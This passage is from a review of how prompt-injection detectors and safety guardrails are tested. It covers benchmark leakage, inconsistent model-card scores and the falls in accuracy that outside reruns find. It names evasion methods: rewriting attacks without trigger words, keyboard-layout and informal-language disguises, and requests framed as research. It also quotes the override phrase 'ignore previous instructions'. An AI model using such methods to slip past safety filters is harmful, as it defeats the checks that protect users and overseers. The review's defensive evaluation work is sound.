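To investigate further, Fomin split the activations into features, each ideally corresponding to one recognizable pattern in the text. The attack detector gives each feature a weight, and a large weight means that the feature strongly affects the verdict. Fomin retrained the detector with each dataset left out in turn and calculated

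retention = (weight with one dataset left out) / (weight with all datasets included)

for each feature, keeping the lowest value. If a feature's weight fell from 2.0 to 0.1 when one dataset was missing, its retention would be 0.05. Its usefulness would have depended almost entirely on that dataset, and Fomin calls such features shortcuts.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. Eight of these barely separated attacks from benign prompts. The other six separated the two well when all the datasets were included, so checking which features respond to attacks would not have exposed them. The 0.5 cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and the share of shortcuts ranges from 14% to 56% under other reasonable cutoffs.

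Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 14 features changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Removing the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset made results slightly worse overall. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of attacks but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies a dataset also seems to help in recognizing its attacks, which would make the two hard to separate. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

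The 8.4-point gap comes from Fomin's own classifiers, not published tools. A detector of a different design could have a larger or smaller gap, so subtracting 8.4 points from the AUC on a model card would not reliably correct it. Leaving out a dataset can also be too easy a test if a similar one stays in the training data. Fomin therefore merged the collections Gandalf and Mosscap, which both consist of attempts to get a password out of a chatbot with the same instructions.

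### New kinds of attack

A dataset left out of training may still contain the same kinds of attack as the training data. Behring therefore also tested the detectors trained on direct injections against kinds of attack missing from their training data. This test used 1,101 texts from five other datasets. The 412 attacks among them included injections hidden in third-party content, injections aimed at agents that use tools, and jailbreak-style questions.

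Behring's main metric was the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots a detector's precision against its recall at every threshold, and a perfect detector has an area of 1. On familiar attacks, a simple detector based on word and character frequencies scored 0.971 and the fine-tuned language model 0.974. On the outside test, no detector scored above 0.364, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.293.

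Unlike AUC, this metric depends on the share of attacks in the test. A detector that orders texts at random scores about the same as that share, which is 0.374 (412 of 1,101) for the outside texts and around 0.5 for the familiar data, which Behring describes as balanced. Part of the fall from 0.974 to 0.293 therefore reflects the different mix of texts. The mix doesn't explain all of it, because the fine-tuned model's AUC also fell, from nearly perfect to below chance.

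Behring suggests that detectors did worse than chance because they had learned phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They would then give high scores to harmless texts containing such phrases and low scores to real attacks without them. Of the 689 benign texts in the outside test, 339 came from NotInject, a dataset of harmless texts written to look like injections. This explanation fits the results, but Behring did not check it against individual predictions. A test with fewer of these imitations would probably have produced a less extreme result.

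Behring concludes that new kinds of attack are a bigger problem than new sources. But the fine-tuned model did worse on left-out collections of direct injections, which suggests that sources matter too.

Thresholds didn't hold on new data either. Behring set the fine-tuned model's threshold to flag at most 1% of benign validation texts, but the model flagged 11.5% of the benign texts in the test. A publisher who reports "1% false positives" may have chosen the threshold correctly, yet that rate may be far off on different data.

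### Benchmarks in the training data

A public benchmark is a fair test only for detectors that haven't been trained on it, and public datasets are the easiest training data to find. Some publishers deliberately train on a benchmark's data. For example, astoreyai further trained the second version of Protect AI's detector on deepset's training prompts "for improved recall on this benchmark". On deepset's 116 test prompts, the number of attacks detected rose from 22 to 49 out of 60, raising recall from 36.7% to 81.7%.

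astoreyai states this openly, and fitting a detector to the data it will face is good practice. But the higher score shows how well the detector handles deepset's kind of prompt, and a chart that ranked it against detectors without that training would be unfair. The same card has results for a combination of detectors that includes this one. On deepset's test, its recall and F1 imply a precision of about 96%. On two other public datasets, the implied precision is about 68% and 70%, although a different class balance could account for some of the fall.

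Sometimes only the company that made a detector can tell whether it trained on a benchmark. Behring lists deepset's prompts among the training data for both versions of Protect AI's detector. If that is right, the 36.7% recall that astoreyai measured for the second version, before any further training, is surprisingly low. Perhaps the second version did not train on those prompts, or trained on them and learned little.

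Leakage can happen before a publisher starts work, because most detectors are built on a general language model that another company trained on huge amounts of web text. Goehausen and Sousa argue that, for any modern model, this text almost certainly includes datasets such as deepset's. They don't measure the effect, which may be small if the model read the prompts without their labels. Detectors built on DeBERTa avoid this kind of leakage because Microsoft released that model before these datasets existed.

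### A publisher that audited itself

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report what they found when they checked their own guardrail for leakage. The guardrail, also called HiveTraceGuard-Pro, is a small generative model from HiveTraceLab that judges Russian and English text. The team trained it on 464,092 examples and compared it with 34 other guardrails. It missed four of the 4,417 prompt injections in a Russian set, a recall of 0.999. The next-best recall among the 15 guardrails in the team's detailed comparison was 0.930.

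The team first checked for overlap while assembling the training data, by looking for three-word sequences shared between candidate examples and four internal test sets. This rule replaced one based on four-character sequences, which had removed 92–96% of the candidates, too many to be useful. Some stages dropped any example with more than 50% overlap, but the stage that supplied most of the data dropped only exact matches of at least 40 characters. The Russian injection set was not one of the four test sets, so the team did not screen the training data against it.

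After training, the team scanned all 736,803 training texts for matches with every test set except one small one that it had held in reserve. To check that the scan worked, the team planted test examples in the training data. Exact copies got the maximum overlap score of 1, and copies with 20% cut off got at least 0.70. The scan found substantial overlap in four test sets, and the team rescored its model without the overlapping examples.

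| Test set | Overlap with the training data | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injections | at least 27.1% | recall changes by less than 0.001 |
| Aegis-2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 falls from 0.823 to 0.809 under the strictest rule |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | recall falls from 0.806 to 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 changes by at most 0.017 |

The last column offers little reassurance about the Russian injections, because removing the matches could hardly have lowered recall. Removing 27.1% of the set leaves about 3,220 attacks, and even if all four misses were among them, recall would fall only from 0.9991 to 0.9988. Oblakov and colleagues make the same point and warn readers not to treat 0.999 as an independent estimate. The test set also came from a collection that was one of their training sources, so even the attacks without a match may closely resemble the training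 data.

The true overlap could be higher than 27.1%, because the scan can't detect translations or heavily disguised text. It found an overlap of only 0.07% for the team's English injection set, which is a translation of the same 4,417 attacks. A publisher with only the English set could have run this scan and honestly reported a clean test.

#### Tests that shaped the training

The team also used three of the four internal test sets during development to decide which changes to keep, and did not record how often it used each one. This is the checkpoint problem on a larger scale, with the team choosing between training recipes instead of epochs.

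A test can influence training even when the two share no prompts. An early version of the guardrail missed 67.5% of harmful Russian requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The team found that its training software and test software converted a few letters differently. It changed the training software to match the test and adjusted the mix of disguised examples, and the miss rate fell to 12.5%. Fixing the mismatch was reasonable, but the lower rate partly reflects training on the test's conventions. Harmful requests rewritten in informal language, a disguise the team never used in training, still got past the guardrail 30.7% of the time.

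The fourth set, with 156 attack requests and 156 replies, was held in reserve. The team ran the finished model on it once and changed nothing afterward. The guardrail caught 91.0% of the requests, slightly more than the 88.6% on its main Russian development set. It did much worse on the replies, wrongly flagging 40 of the 71 safe ones (56.3%), compared with 4.3% and 19.3% on two development sets.

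Most of the safe replies in the reserved set were unusual: a chatbot stayed in character during an attempted jailbreak but wrote nothing harmful. This, rather than over-tuning on the development sets, may explain the jump in false alarms. With so few replies, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 67%, but even 45% is more than twice the worse of the two development results.

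#### The ranking without its own tests

The team ranked all 35 guardrails by a combined score over 19 groups of benchmarks. HiveTraceGuard-Pro came third with 0.7432, just ahead of a guardrail with 0.7420. Three of the 19 groups were the team's own test sets, including the Russian injections. Without those three, HiveTraceGuard-Pro scored 0.7153 and came fifth. The remaining 16 groups include Aegis-2.0, S-Eval and ToxicChat, which overlap with HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data. The other guardrails may have similar overlaps, but the team could not scan their training data.

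HiveTraceLab has released the model but not its training data, internal test sets or evaluation code, so outsiders can't repeat the search for overlap. But they can run the guardrail on Russian attacks written after its release, which can't have been in the training data.

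## Do the numbers on a card agree with each other and with the stated class balance?

Outsiders can check a detector's reported metrics for consistency using only its model card. Accuracy, precision and recall are all calculated from the same four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives), and together they determine what share of the test set was attacks. If the publisher also states the class balance, that share should match it. This check is simpler than searching the training data for test prompts, as HiveTraceLab did, which outsiders usually can't do.

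### How three scores reveal the class balance

The made-up test described at the start had 1,000 prompts, 200 of them attacks. The detector missed 20 attacks and raised 40 false alarms, for a total of 60 errors, which is 0.3 per attack and 0.06 per prompt. Dividing 0.06 by 0.3 gives 0.2 attacks per prompt, so 20% of the test set was attacks.

A reader who has only the scores can do the same calculation. Here A stands for accuracy, P for precision, R for recall and N for the number of prompts in the test.

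1. Recall gives the missed attacks: (1 − R) × attacks.
2. The detector catches R × attacks. For each caught attack there are (1 − P)/P false alarms, so it raises R × (1 − P)/P × attacks in total.
3. Accuracy gives all the errors together: (1 − A) × N.

The first two quantities must add up to the third. Dividing both sides by N and rearranging gives

share of attacks = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

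The formula needs accuracy, precision and recall. F1 can replace a missing precision or recall value, but it can't replace accuracy because it is calculated from precision and recall alone. The formula also can't check a detector with no errors, because it becomes zero divided by zero and a perfect score is possible at any class balance.

If a card gives the share of benign prompts that the detector let through, an even quicker check is whether accuracy lies between that share and recall. It must, because accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by the class balance.

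### A card that doesn't add up

The card for *DeBERTa Prompt Injection Guard*, whose figures did not fit together, makes a good worked example. The hub lists the model as karanjaxyz/deberta-prompt-guard. Its publisher, thirtyninetythree, reports a class balance of 33% injections and 67% safe prompts, with an accuracy of 98.27%, a precision of 98.49% and a recall of 97.82%. The formula gives

0.0173 / (0.0218 + 0.9782 × 0.0151 / 0.9849) = 0.0173 / 0.0368 = 0.470

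The scores therefore imply that 47% of the test set was injections. Rounding can't explain the difference from 33%, because it could only move the result between 46.8% and 47.3%. With 33% injections, the same precision and recall would have produced an accuracy of about 98.8%. The reported accuracy is about half a point lower, which means about 40% more errors.

The reported recall of 97.82% is also hard to reconcile with the size of the test set. thirtyninetythree lists about 1,450 jailbreak prompts and 2,900 safe ones, split 80/20 between training and testing, so the test set should contain about 870 prompts, including 290 attacks. With exactly 290 attacks, a recall of 97.82% is impossible, because six misses give 97.93% and seven give 97.59%.

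The counts on the card are approximate, and a test with 275 attacks and six misses could match the stated recall but not the stated precision of 98.49%. Four false alarms would give a precision of 98.53%, and five would give 98.18%. Trying every possible number of attacks shows that matching both scores takes at least 733. The smallest test that fits all four scores, including F1, has 735 attacks among about 1,560 prompts. Those 735 attacks would be half of all the jailbreak prompts on the card.

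#### Innocent explanations

Some publishers average precision and recall over the attack and benign classes, with equal weight, instead of reporting them for attacks alone. If thirtyninetythree did this, the scores would imply about 37% attacks, which is much closer to 33%. A random 20% sample of the data would usually be 30% to 36% attacks, so 37% would be unusual but possible. However, no whole-number counts in a test of about 870 prompts produce these averaged scores either.

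Another kind of average weights each class by its size. Recall averaged this way always equals accuracy, because both are the share of all prompts that the detector judged correctly. The card's recall and accuracy differ, so its recall can't be this kind of average.

A typing error is also possible. If the accuracy were 98.77% instead of 98.27%, the scores would fit a test set in which one third of the examples are attacks. Changing that one digit would resolve the mismatch in class balance, but the reported precision and recall would still be possible only on a test set more than twice as large as the one described.

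The scores may instead come from a larger and more balanced test set than the 20% split, in which case they may be correct and the description wrong. The scores could also be averages over several runs or batches, which don't have to fit any single table of counts. The card doesn't mention a different test set or averaging.

The description and the scores do not fit each other, but we can't tell from this which figure is wrong or whether the detector is bad. The hub showed seven downloads in a month, so few people are likely to have relied on this card. One example also can't show how common such mismatches are.

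### Other cards

The same formula gives mixed results for three other detectors.

| Scores | Stated share of attacks | Share implied by the scores, allowing for rounding | Do they fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| thirtyninetythree | 33% | 46.8–47.3% | no |
| Protect AI's first version, after epoch 1 or 2 | about 30% | 10–19% | no |
| Protect AI's first version, main results | about 30% | 8–38% | can't tell |
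| *Prompt Injection Guardrail*, test split | "class-balanced" | 49.5–50.2% | yes |
| alvi42 | not stated | almost anything | can't tell |

The first version of Protect AI's detector has had far more users, with about 20,300 downloads listed on Protect AI's hub page. The *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* states a mix of about 30% injections and 70% "good prompts", under a heading that covers both training and evaluation data. It also reports scores after each of the three training epochs. The scores after the first two epochs imply 10–19% injections, and those after the third imply 6–21%.

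This mismatch is easier to explain than the first one. The sentence before the 30% figure describes the training data, so the evaluation data may have had fewer injections. The main results at the top of the card also match none of the three epochs. For instance, their precision is 0.9998, while the table gives 0.9995 after the last epoch. The main results may come from a separate test set, which would be good practice, but the card doesn't describe one.

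The main results are rounded too coarsely for the formula to settle the question. An accuracy of 0.9999 could mean 0.5 to 1.5 errors per 10,000 prompts, so the implied share of attacks is uncertain by a similar factor. The better a detector's scores, the more decimal places a reader needs to check them. alvi42 rounds both accuracy and recall to 1.00, so readers can't check them this way. Publishing the four counts would avoid this problem.

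The scores reported for *Prompt Injection Guardrail* agree with each other and with the stated class balance. The test split has 2,112 prompts, and the scores fit only confusion matrices with 21 missed attacks and 12 false alarms. The number of attacks must then be between 1,053 and 1,057, and an exactly balanced test would have 1,056.

astoreyai's scores on deepset's 116 test prompts pass as well. They fit only one table: 49 attacks caught, 11 missed, one false alarm and 55 benign prompts passed. Bhutto's scores for a different detector on the same split also point to 60 attacks, so two publishers who worked separately agree about the data.

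### Checking every possible table

Checking counts by hand is slow, but software can do it. *Testing the consistency of performance scores reported for binary classification problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2024) describes a general method that works with 20 scores. The method is available as a free Python package, which *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) introduces.

The package needs the reported scores, how far rounding could have moved them, and a description of the test. For an ordinary test set, that description is just the number of attacks and the number of benign prompts. The only unknowns are then how many attacks were caught and how many benign prompts were passed, since subtraction gives the misses and false alarms.

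The simplest method would try every combination of the two unknowns. A test with 290 attacks and 580 benign prompts has 291 × 581 = 169,071 combinations, which a computer can check quickly, but larger tests take much longer. The package therefore uses a shortcut:

1. Assume a number of caught attacks, starting with zero.
2. For each reported score, calculate the range of passed benign prompts that would produce it, allowing for rounding.
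3. Check whether any whole number lies in all of these ranges. If one does, the scores are possible and the search stops.
4. Otherwise, try the next number of caught attacks. If none works, the scores are impossible for this test.

In an example by Fazekas and Kovács, a test has 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative items (for a detector, attacks and benign prompts). Three reported scores, including an accuracy of 0.6801, leave only two possible tables out of about six million. No table fits if either the accuracy is changed to 0.6811 or the user enters 1,100 positive items instead of 1,000.

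#### What a failure proves

The method doesn't estimate probabilities, so it can't raise a false alarm by chance. If no table fits, the reported scores can't have come from the test that the user described. According to mlscorecheck's *Binary classification* documentation, either the scores or the assumptions about the dataset must then be wrong. The package can't determine which.

The result is therefore only as reliable as the description. If a user entered exactly 290 attacks and 580 safe prompts for thirtyninetythree's card, the package would report an inconsistency, but this would prove little because the card gives only approximate counts. The user has to try the whole plausible range of counts before concluding that the scores don't fit.

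Averaged scores need a different test. A publisher using cross-validation can add up the counts from all the folds and calculate each score once, or calculate a score for each fold and average the results. In one of Fazekas and Kovács's examples, accuracy is 0.8290 either way, but precision is 0.7465 with the first method and 0.7606 with the second. A reader who assumed the wrong method could see an error where there was none. The package has a test for averaged scores, but it doesn't cover precision or F1.

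#### Why a pass proves little

Reported scores can be wrong and still agree with each other and with the class balance. The fewer scores a publisher reports, and the fewer decimal places it gives, the more confusion matrices are consistent with them. Fazekas and Kovács measured how often their method would catch a particular mistake in studies that predict premature birth. It caught the mistake 71% of the time with three scores given to four decimal places, and less often with fewer decimal places.

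Small typing errors were easier to find in skin lesion classification. When researchers changed only the last digit of the accuracy, the method detected the error every time if the scores had at least three decimal places. These rates depend on the size of the test set and the kind of error, so they don't apply directly to detectors.

Scores can be consistent even when the test is bad. A detector that had memorized its test prompts would pass the consistency check, as would one tested only on easy attacks. For example, *Prompt Injection Guardrail* passes the check on its main test, but its publisher tells readers to rely on a different test.

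### What the method has found in published research

The package's published uses are in medicine, but they are relevant to detectors because they involve the same scores and publishers of safety tools could make the same mistakes.

The largest study covers software that finds blood vessels in photographs of the retina by classifying each pixel. The photograph is a disk inside a rectangular frame, and about 30% of the pixels lie outside the disk. Those pixels obviously contain no vessels, so including them makes any program look more accurate. Fazekas and Kovács tested whether the scores in the 100 most-cited papers were consistent with either including or excluding these pixels. About 30% of the papers reported scores that fit neither. For the rest, they could work out which pixels had been counted, and they found that papers compared scores calculated in different ways.

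A publisher could inflate a detector's accuracy in the same way by adding many easy benign prompts, such as "What is machine learning?". The number of missed attacks would stay the same, but errors would make up a smaller share of the results. The scores would reflect the new class balance, so a reader could notice the change if the card stated a different balance.

The premature-birth studies show that inconsistent scores can even reveal leakage. The dataset has 38 positive recordings and 262 negative ones, so researchers often generate artificial positive examples to balance the classes. This is fine if they do it only within the training data, but if they do it before splitting the data, examples closely related to the test examples end up in training. Another team had found this mistake in 11 papers through the laborious process of rebuilding their methods.

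One of those papers reported an accuracy of 0.9447, with a recall of 0.9139 on positive examples and 0.9733 on negative ones. Fazekas and Kovács tried all 918 ways of dividing the original recordings into five parts, and none could produce these scores. They found a division that worked when they assumed that the test data also included artificial examples, which brought the number of positives to 244.

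A rough calculation points to the same problem. Accuracy lies between the other two scores, and its position implies that (0.9733 − 0.9447) / (0.9733 − 0.9139) = 48% of the test examples were positive. That matches a set of 244 positives and 262 negatives, but only 13% of the original data is positive. The scores are averages over five parts, which makes the result approximate, but the gap between 48% and 13% is far too large for that to matter.

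For skin lesions, the researchers chose the ten most-cited papers in a survey and could test seven. Of the 139 sets of scores in those seven, 30 were inconsistent. Twenty of these came from one paper, and no explanation the researchers tried could reconcile them with the test data. Four came from another paper and were inconsistent because they were weighted by class size. The remaining six, spread over three papers, looked like typing errors.

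These rates are weak evidence about model cards, which go through no peer review but also describe simpler tests. Kovács and Fazekas don't report checking the cards on a model hub, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so since. Automating the check would be difficult because many publishers put their scores in free text and don't give the class counts. The three-score formula needs less information and could at least flag cards for closer checking. Outsiders' results need checking too, since at least one published rerun contains an impossible score.

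### When the balance of the dataset is unclear

A mismatch can also arise before anyone trains a detector, if a public dataset's description doesn't match its labels. Nobody seems to have documented such a case for a prompt-injection dataset, although perhaps few people have checked. Anyone can easily check a public dataset by downloading it and counting the labels.

The numbers can also disagree for more ordinary reasons. HiddenLayer's review of public datasets describes one with three labels: benign prompts, prompt injections and direct requests for harmful behavior. A publisher who trains a two-class detector on it has to count the harmful requests as attacks, count them as benign or leave them out, and each choice gives a different class balance. If a card names only the dataset, readers can't tell which balance the test had.

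Sampling also changes the class balance. For the collection with 262,000 training rows, HiddenLayer suggests about 10,000 examples per class are enough for most purposes. A publisher who follows this advice with an imbalanced dataset would get a test set with equal classes, but might still copy the original balance into the card.

Even a correct count of labels may not give the true share of attacks, because some labels can be wrong, as in A4Ash's source data. Consistency checks use only the labels, so they can't detect these errors.

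### Why the balance matters in use

Test designers need enough attacks to measure recall, so it's reasonable for attacks to make up a third or half of the prompts. But attacks are much rarer in real traffic, so users can't expect the 98.49% precision on thirtyninetythree's card in an ordinary application.

The false positive rate makes it possible to estimate precision elsewhere. For thirtyninetythree's detector, the reported scores and the implied 47% share of attacks give a false positive rate of about 1.3%. If q is the share of attacks in real traffic and F is the false positive rate, then

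precision = qR / [qR + (1 − q)F]

The table applies this to 100,000 messages, assuming that recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

| Share of attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (implied test set) | 45,975 | 705 | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| 10% | 9,782 | 1,198 | 89% | 98.6% |
| 1% | 978 | 1,317 | 43% | 98.7% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,329 | 7% | 98.7% |

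If one message in 100 is an attack, more than half of the detector's alarms are false. If one in 1,000 is an attack, about 93% are false. Accuracy rises slightly as attacks become rarer, but at one in 1,000, a detector that flagged nothing would be even more accurate, at 99.9%.

The mismatch on the card makes these estimates uncertain. If one third of the test set was attacks and the accuracy figure is a typo, the false positive rate is only 0.75%. Precision would then be 57% when 1% of messages are attacks, and 12% when 0.1% are. A user can't tell from the card which estimate is right.

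Even when a card's scores are consistent, the tool's precision can be much lower where attacks are rare. The 12 false alarms that fit the *Prompt Injection Guardrail* scores are about 1.1% of the benign prompts in its test split. If 1% of prompts were attacks, its precision would be about 47%, compared with the 98.85% on the card.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Asking a user to rephrase a message is a small inconvenience, and a system might tolerate 13 such requests per 1,000 messages. False alarms matter more if they block a customer's order or require a human reviewer. For 90% precision with 1% attacks, thirtyninetythree's detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.11%, a twelfth of the implied rate. The card's test couldn't measure a rate that low, because 0.11% of its 580 safe prompts is less than one false alarm.

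## How do scores change when other people rerun the tools?

The scores on a model card can pass every arithmetic check and still overstate how well the tool will work for the next user. The direct way to check is to rerun the tool, on the original test data if the publisher released it and on similar data otherwise. Outsiders have done this for several well-known guardrails and detectors, and most of the results are worse than a user would hope. How much a bad result counts against the original score depends on what else changed between the two tests.

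### 500 sentiment classifiers

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of reported and measured scores on a hub. It covers sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive, neutral or negative, rather than safety tools. Many of these classifiers are fine-tuned versions of small language models like the ones behind most detectors. But people don't usually write text to evade a sentiment classifier, so the figures don't carry over directly to tools that face attackers.

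Kadasi and colleagues examined the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded three-class sentiment models on Hugging Face in August 2024. Four annotators each marked 39 elements of every card as fully present, partly present or missing. They found that 74% of the cards had no information about evaluation, and about 60% gave no score.

Those two figures are hard to reconcile, because if 40% of the models had a score, at most 60% could lack all information about evaluation. The 74% may be an average over the items in the evaluation section, since a card can include results but leave out the test data.

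The team then ran the models on three public datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news, and compared the results with the F1 scores on the cards. About 88% of the models scored lower than the figures on their cards. In the abstract, Kadasi and colleagues write that 88% of model authors "overstate their models' performance".

The experiment doesn't support that wording. Almost none of the cards identified their test data, so the team couldn't repeat the original tests and used the three public datasets instead. A publisher who honestly reported 0.85 on hotel reviews would count as overstating if the model got 0.80 on tweets. The result shows that the scores transfer poorly to other text, but it isn't evidence of false reporting.

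The 88% also covers far fewer than 500 models, since only about 200 reported a score. According to a footnote, the team also excluded 10% of models for not reporting the right kind of F1 and about 4% because they failed to run. If both are percentages of all 500, about 130 models remain, and 88% of those is about 114. If the 10% were already counted among the models with no score, about 180 remain, and 88% of those is about 158. Either way, the team showed a shortfall for less than a third of the models it studied.

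#### Errors in both directions

The rerun inflated the models' scores because the team tested them on each complete dataset, including the training split. At least 55 of the 500 models had been trained on one of these datasets, so they were tested partly on their own training data.

Other features of the test made the models look worse. The tweets are in English, but the 500 models include classifiers for German, Arabic, Japanese and Swedish. Kadasi and colleagues cite a German model as an example of a popular model that performs poorly, because it ranked 12th in downloads but only 266th on the easier tweets.

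A few of the models don't seem to be sentiment classifiers. Judging by its name, *bert-base-portuguese-cased-assin-entailment* detects whether one Portuguese sentence follows from another. It probably got into the sample because entailment models also have an output called "neutral". Another problem is that 23% of the models had outputs with names like "LABEL_0", which don't show which sentiment each output stands for. Matching outputs to the wrong sentiments would give a good classifier a very low score.

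#### New comments from Reddit

To build a test set that no model could have seen, the team collected mostly political comments from Reddit forums about ten Asian countries and had four students label 1,000 of them. The models' mean F1 was 0.74 on their model cards but 0.41 on the Reddit comments, not far above the roughly 0.33 expected from random guessing with three equally common classes.

The two means don't seem to cover the same models. The first can include only models with a score on their card, while the second appears to include all 500, some of which have names like *testing_model*. The labels were also uncertain. The students' agreement was only 0.46 on a scale like Cohen's kappa, so even an excellent classifier would have lost points. Scores would probably still fall a lot after allowing for these problems, because political arguments full of slang and sarcasm are very different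 from product reviews.

Downloads were a poor guide to which models did well. The correlation between download rank and F1 was 0.27 on the Reddit comments and no higher on any of the public datasets. This is partly because the top 100 models accounted for more than 99.99% of all downloads, so the order of the other 400 is based on very few downloads. The study is weaker evidence on whether downloads help in choosing among the models that people actually use.

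### Ten guardrails on old and new prompts

The closest equivalent for safety tools is *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten guardrails from Meta, Google, IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba and others on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Young measured the scores on both sets, so the comparison doesn't depend on how publishers report their results.

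Every guardrail in the comparison did worse on the new prompts than on the public ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but fell 57.2 percentage points to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

However, about 38% of the public prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones (7%). A guardrail that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. That drop of more than 31 points would look like a failure to generalize, even though the guardrail treated every prompt the same.

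Young also gives each guardrail's accuracy on all attacks and on all benign prompts, which lets us estimate how many attacks it caught in each set. The last column of the table assumes that each guardrail passed the ten new benign prompts at its usual rate. With only ten of these prompts, the estimates for new attacks could be off by up to seven points.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public → new | Gap in points | Attacks caught, public → new (estimated) |
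|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% → 30% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% → 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% → 23% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% → 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% → 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% → 48% |

On attacks alone, Llama Guard 3 8B shows almost no gap. It did poorly on both sets, catching about a fifth of the attacks in each. Qwen3Guard did get worse at catching attacks, and its drop on them is about as large as the headline figure or larger.

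Granite Guardian 3.2 5B looks weaker than its small gap suggests. It handled only 65.7% of benign prompts correctly. Young reports that it blocked 49.9% of attacks and let 12.5% through, so more than a third apparently got no readable verdict. In 11.1% of all its responses, it answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it, sometimes writing the harmful text it should have blocked. Some applications might block a prompt that gets no verdict, while others might let it pass.

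#### Instructions and definitions

Generative guardrails need instructions, and the wording can change the score. Young ran five of them with seven instruction templates. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, so changing the template alone could put a rerun 20 points off the publisher's score. Qwen3Guard-8B stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, which suggests that the template did not cause its sharp drop in score on the new prompts.

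The scores may differ partly because the new prompts reflect a different idea of what to block. The public attacks are mostly blunt requests for harmful content and well-known jailbreaks. More than half of the new prompts present a request as research or corporate business. Some are requests for an exception to a shop's refund policy, which is outside the scope of a guardrail trained to recognize violence, crime and abuse. Another is a question about which household chemicals one should never mix, and Young counts letting such a borderline question through as an error.

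The people who labeled the new prompts agreed closely (kappa = 0.89), so they applied one definition consistently, but Alibaba or Google may have trained their guardrails on a different one. Some of the 57-point gap may therefore come from differing definitions of the task. Outsiders can't easily estimate how much, because Young withheld detailed attack templates to prevent misuse.

The remaining explanation is that Qwen3Guard's training data included the public prompts or close copies. This is plausible because the largest public source is a collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, and Qwen3Guard was released in 2025 after being trained on more than a million examples. Young says contamination is possible but that the experiment can't prove it.

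### False alarms on harmless prompts

Young's new prompts were nearly all attacks, but a tool can also be tested on only harmless prompts to count its false alarms. Li and Liu (2024) created the NotInject dataset for this purpose in *InjecGuard*. It supplied the harmless imitations in Behring's outside test. They looked for words that are much more common in injections than in ordinary requests, such as "ignore", and had a language model write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. After checking the sentences by hand, they had 339 prompts.

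Li and Liu tried published detectors on 339 harmless prompts, and most failed badly. Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the prompts, deepset's detector 95%, one from fmops 94%, and the second version of Protect AI's detector 43%. These detectors had apparently learned to react to the words themselves. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one of the harmless prompts, but it caught only 28% of the attacks in Li and Liu's other tests.

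Li and Liu then trained their own detector, InjecGuard, to avoid the problem. After a first round of training, they fed it every entry in its vocabulary one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts around these words, added the texts to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. On NotInject, the false alarm rate fell from 36% to 13%.

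The 1,000 training texts closely resemble NotInject, although Li and Liu point out that they did not train on it. The same language model wrote both sets, following the same pattern of one, two or three trigger words. NotInject is therefore an easier test for InjecGuard than for its competitors, even if the two sets share no sentences.

*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, renamed the InjecGuard detector and reported a 30.4% lead over the best existing model. The preprint reported a relative lead of 30.8%. InjecGuard's accuracy averaged 83.5% across the three kinds of test, compared with 63.8% for Protect AI's detector, a difference of 19.7 percentage points.

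#### PIGuard in later tests

PIGuard has held up on the kind of prompt it was designed for. Mozilla.ai measured a false positive rate of 8.4% on NotInject, better than the original 13%, and its documentation page *PIGuard* lists the result with a contamination warning. The unrounded figure, 0.0842105, equals 8 out of 95. No whole number of errors among NotInject's 339 prompts gives that value, so Mozilla.ai must have used a subset of 95, 190 or 285 prompts. If it used 95, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 16%, a range that includes the original 13%.

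PIGuard has done worse on other text. As described earlier, Liu found that it flagged 20% of the harmless texts in a simulated workplace at the usual threshold of 0.5. Someone who converted the model to another file format had the same problem, and recommends a threshold of 0.9 in the card for *PIGuard onnx* because 0.5 blocks too much benign text. But a higher threshold can miss more attacks, as Liu's test showed.

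The worst published result for InjecGuard is probably a mistake. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tested five detectors on prompts for six kinds of assistant, such as shopping, travel and Python programming. They hid attacks inside ordinary requests, rewrote the attacks to avoid the usual trigger words, and put trigger words into harmless requests. For five of the six kinds of assistant, InjecGuard missed at least 98% of the attacks and flagged at least 98% of the harmless prompts.

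To flag almost every harmless prompt and miss almost every attack, a detector has to separate the two almost perfectly but reverse the labels. A detector that couldn't tell them apart wouldn't make both errors this often, since flagging everything would catch every attack and flagging nothing would raise no false alarms. Relying only on trigger words could produce this result here, because the harmless prompts contained them and the attacks didn't, but InjecGuard's training had largely removed that reliance.

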